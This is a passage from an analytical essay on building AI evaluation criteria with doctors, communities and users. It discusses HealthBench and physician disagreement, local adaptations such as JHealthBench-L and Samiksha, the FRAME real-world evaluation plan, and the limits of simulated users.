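OpenAI consulted doctors on the criteria for HealthBench, its benchmark of health conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports 262 doctors in 60 countries and 5,000 conversations. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion consists of a specific expectation, a positive or negative number of points, and a judgement of whether the answer meets the expectation. A conversation's score is the total points for the criteria met, divided by the maximum number of positive points.

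Suppose someone describes a sudden, severe headache. Under doctors' criteria, an answer might earn 10 points for sending them to hospital and 5 for asking about other symptoms, and lose 6 for recommending a drug that could worsen a bleed. An answer that sends them to hospital but also recommends the drug would score (10 − 6)/15, or 27%. These criteria give a model credit for seeking missing information and referring emergencies, while a multiple-choice exam would probably have tested only whether it recognised the bleed.

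The doctors often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. The doctors, usually two per case, disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and in 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. Differences in how strict individual doctors were explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, so removing the harshest graders would hardly reduce disagreement.

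Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds that doctors disagreed, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Benchmark makers could therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by writing fuller cases, but most of the disagreement remains unexplained. OpenAI described it as inherent in the exercise and did not try to eliminate it. OpenAI's automatic grader agrees with doctors about as often as doctors agree with each other.

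Criteria from doctors in 60 countries can still be wrong for a particular country. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo et al., 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan. GPT-5.5 drafted the changes with citations to Japanese sources. A specialist then accepted or revised each draft, and two other doctors reviewed the result without knowing who or what had written each item. A group centred on the study's physician co-authors settled the remaining disputes.

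Some changes were simple, such as replacing a foreign ambulance number with 119. Others affected the reasoning behind a criterion. In one case about cough syrup, a criterion with only the product name changed would have penalised a true statement, because the Japanese version has different ingredients. The specialists rewrote 4.4% of the criteria from scratch, and the reviewers approved 93.6% without changes.

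*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why criteria written by experts need to be tested on experts. The researchers had 141 Chinese doctors build 2,500 cases, each with 30 criteria, and a second doctor reviewed every case. They then asked doctors to answer 285 of the cases. The doctors' answers met only 10.2 of the 30 criteria on average, so the researchers gave AI models no credit for answers that met fewer than 10.

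The doctors' lists therefore contained about three times as much as doctors put in their own answers. The doctors who answered may have been in a hurry, or the lists may include things that a good doctor can reasonably leave out. Most doctors would have failed if the pass mark had been 25 out of 30.

### Criteria from patients and communities

Even doctors who know what is medically correct may not know what patients are afraid to ask. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) tried to find this out for Samiksha, a health benchmark in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. They interviewed five Indian civil-society organisations, most of which had run health chatbots. Fifteen native speakers then wrote 810 questions based on their own concerns. One question was whether papaya leaves help against dengue. Another was what to do when older women at home recommend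 breastfeeding right after birth but the hospital's doctors prevent it.

The organisations gave conflicting advice about what makes a good answer. One preferred a reassuring reply, even if it was slightly optimistic, while another wanted complete facts with references. They also reported that community health workers liked short answers and patients liked longer ones. The researchers combined this advice into four criteria: clarity, helpfulness, accuracy, and completeness without wordiness.

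These criteria would suit almost any chatbot, so the consultation seems to have changed the questions much more than the scoring. A benchmark's format can also exclude some of the most specific advice its makers receive. The organisations had stressed that a chatbot should first ask for missing details, but Samiksha tests single replies, and none of the four criteria rewards asking.

In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) got more distinctive criteria by asking about particular objects. They held hour-long workshops with 27 people: ten blind or low-vision people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Participants looked at pictures of objects from their own culture, or heard descriptions of them, and explained what made each picture acceptable or wrong.

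For comparison, the researchers also generated criteria with GPT-4o. Its criteria for a braille notetaker, an electronic device that blind people read by touch, required a display for visual feedback, whereas the blind participants wanted a device that a blind person could use. The participants also preferred pictures of notetakers with a braille keyboard, although many real ones have an ordinary keyboard. This preference is partly a choice about how they want others to see them, which an AI model couldn't have made for them no matter how much information it had about notetakers.

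The researchers dealt with disagreement by leaving out the most contested criteria. For example, participants could not agree whether a guide cane with red reflective tape was acceptable, so the final list doesn't mention tape. The remaining criteria matched the majority's verdict on more than 80% of the workshop images. This was an easy test, because the researchers had derived the criteria from discussions of the same images.

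### Watching what people do

Users can also contribute by showing what happens when they work with a system. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes plans for the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. Organisations would sponsor a study and help design realistic tasks. Large panels of people would do the tasks with an AI system and report where they corrected it, worked around it or gave up. Scripted chatbot sessions would run the same tasks, so that evaluators could compare the ideal case with what people did.

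A group of transport companies might ask which parts of routing and customer notification can run without staff. A conventional test would check whether the AI's route was correct. FRAME's indicators would also include how much rework the AI caused, which groups found it harder to use, and whether people came to rely on it too much.

Context specification turns sponsors' and users' worries into such indicators. Holmes and colleagues illustrate it with the railway, where the recruiters' question about rework becomes the construct "productivity" and the question about who is liable becomes "accountability". Evaluators then list what they would have to observe for each construct. Holmes and colleagues allow an AI model to extract worries from company documents, but they expect evaluators to learn about informal workarounds and time pressure only by talking with staff.

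FRAME's organisers would report how often each pattern occurs in each group and let readers apply their own limits, rather than settle disagreements about what is acceptable. That avoids imposing one group's values, but somebody at the railway would still have to decide how much rework is too much. Schwartz and Waters report no trial results, so it isn't yet clear how well any of this works.

### Cost, subjectivity and capture

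The obvious objection to all these procedures is that they take too long. Engineers want results this week, but a junior programmer's loss of skill may take months to appear. Mondal and Bhardwaj reply that the delay does little harm compared with a bad deployment. Their argument is convincing for a sepsis alarm but much less so for software that tidies up meeting notes. They accept that ordinary benchmarks are adequate for low-stakes comparisons.

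Consultation can also take less money or work than expected. Samiksha's organisers paid 10 rupees per question, or 8,100 rupees (less than $100) for all 810, though the researchers' and coordinators' time must have cost far more. The Japanese specialists saved work by correcting drafts. Johnson and colleagues suggest showing AI-written criteria to a few members of a community and holding full workshops only if those members find serious mistakes.

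Critics also call such criteria subjective. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival medical benchmark, objects that HealthBench's doctors wrote and weighted their criteria without a transparent rationale. GAPS instead generates its criteria automatically from clinical guidelines. Mondal and Bhardwaj answer that a benchmark maker who chooses criteria silently is more subjective. It would be more accurate to say that the silent choice is harder to check, but they propose a sound remedy, which is for evaluators to publish the stakeholders, goals and indicators before collecting results.

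The doctors' criteria are probably less arbitrary than the critics fear. *Position* (2026) checked 1,135 criteria from HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark based on clinicians' own chats. After setting aside 150 that weren't clinical, it found that authoritative guidelines supported about 89% of the rest, or 86% after allowing for errors in the checking, and contradicted 28. This supports the content of the criteria but not their weights, since guidelines rarely specify how much more important one recommended action is than another.

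Organised groups may capture the process. FRAME's sponsors can pose questions and pay for studies, but the university's policies govern the methods, analysis and publication. This should stop sponsors from changing unwelcome answers, but a bank could still pay for a study of how much time its loan software saves and never for one of the customers it wrongly refuses. Samiksha's five organisations took part without pay, which a charity with no staff to spare could not have done. Hisada and colleagues published the doctors' revisions and the reasons for them, so outsiders can at least see both. A needs assessment helps more directly because the evaluator seeks out the people affected instead of waiting for them to come forward.

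### Missing voices

Even a well-run consultation leaves some people out. Samiksha's question writers all used chatbots regularly, and all but one had studied beyond high school. They were between 19 and 36 years old, so their questions about the care of old people came from younger relatives. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their small samples can't represent whole communities, and that dropping contested criteria may reproduce the dominant view. A benchmark maker could instead keep a contested criterion and publish the score with and without it.

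Leaving out a group matters because graders mostly look for what is on the list. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) compared three AI graders on HealthBench's criteria and found that they agreed much more on criteria written for a particular question than on generic ones. But a specific criterion catches an error only if someone thinks to write it. If nobody had asked blind people about the notetaker, a picture showing a screen and no braille could have passed.

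### Comparability

Buyers can no longer compare scores if every hospital and community writes its own criteria, though the Japanese study suggests that this loss may be small. Hisada and colleagues tested 18 models on both the adapted benchmark and a plain translation. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.817, so about 14 of the 153 pairs of models switched order. However, 17.7% of the verdicts on modified criteria changed, compared with 7.3% when the researchers graded the same answers again.

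Someone choosing among the 18 models could therefore have used the translation without much harm, but a Japanese clinic checking whether a model's advice was right for its patients would have needed the local version. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) proposes pairing every overall score with at least one evaluation in which the affected communities decide what counts as success. This is a reasonable compromise, as long as buyers read both results.

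### Simulated users

To save time, Mondal and Bhardwaj would have AI models play the users. In the DevAssist example, a simulated junior engineer shows a 23% loss of unaided skill (also an invented figure) after nine days, long before a study of real people could detect it. The strongest objection they face, in their view, is that a simulated user may share the blind spots of the system under test. They reply that evaluators should first calibrate simulations against data from real deployments, and should never approve a system based on simulations alone.

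The evidence supports that caution. In the Oxford trial of health chatbots, simulated patients named a relevant condition far more often than real people did. AI models also make poor substitutes for users as judges. On Samiksha, two AI judges' ratings correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with human raters' ratings. Calibration might narrow such gaps, but for each kind of user it requires at least one of the slow studies that simulation was meant to replace. A company would probably have to repeat that study whenever a new system changed how people work.
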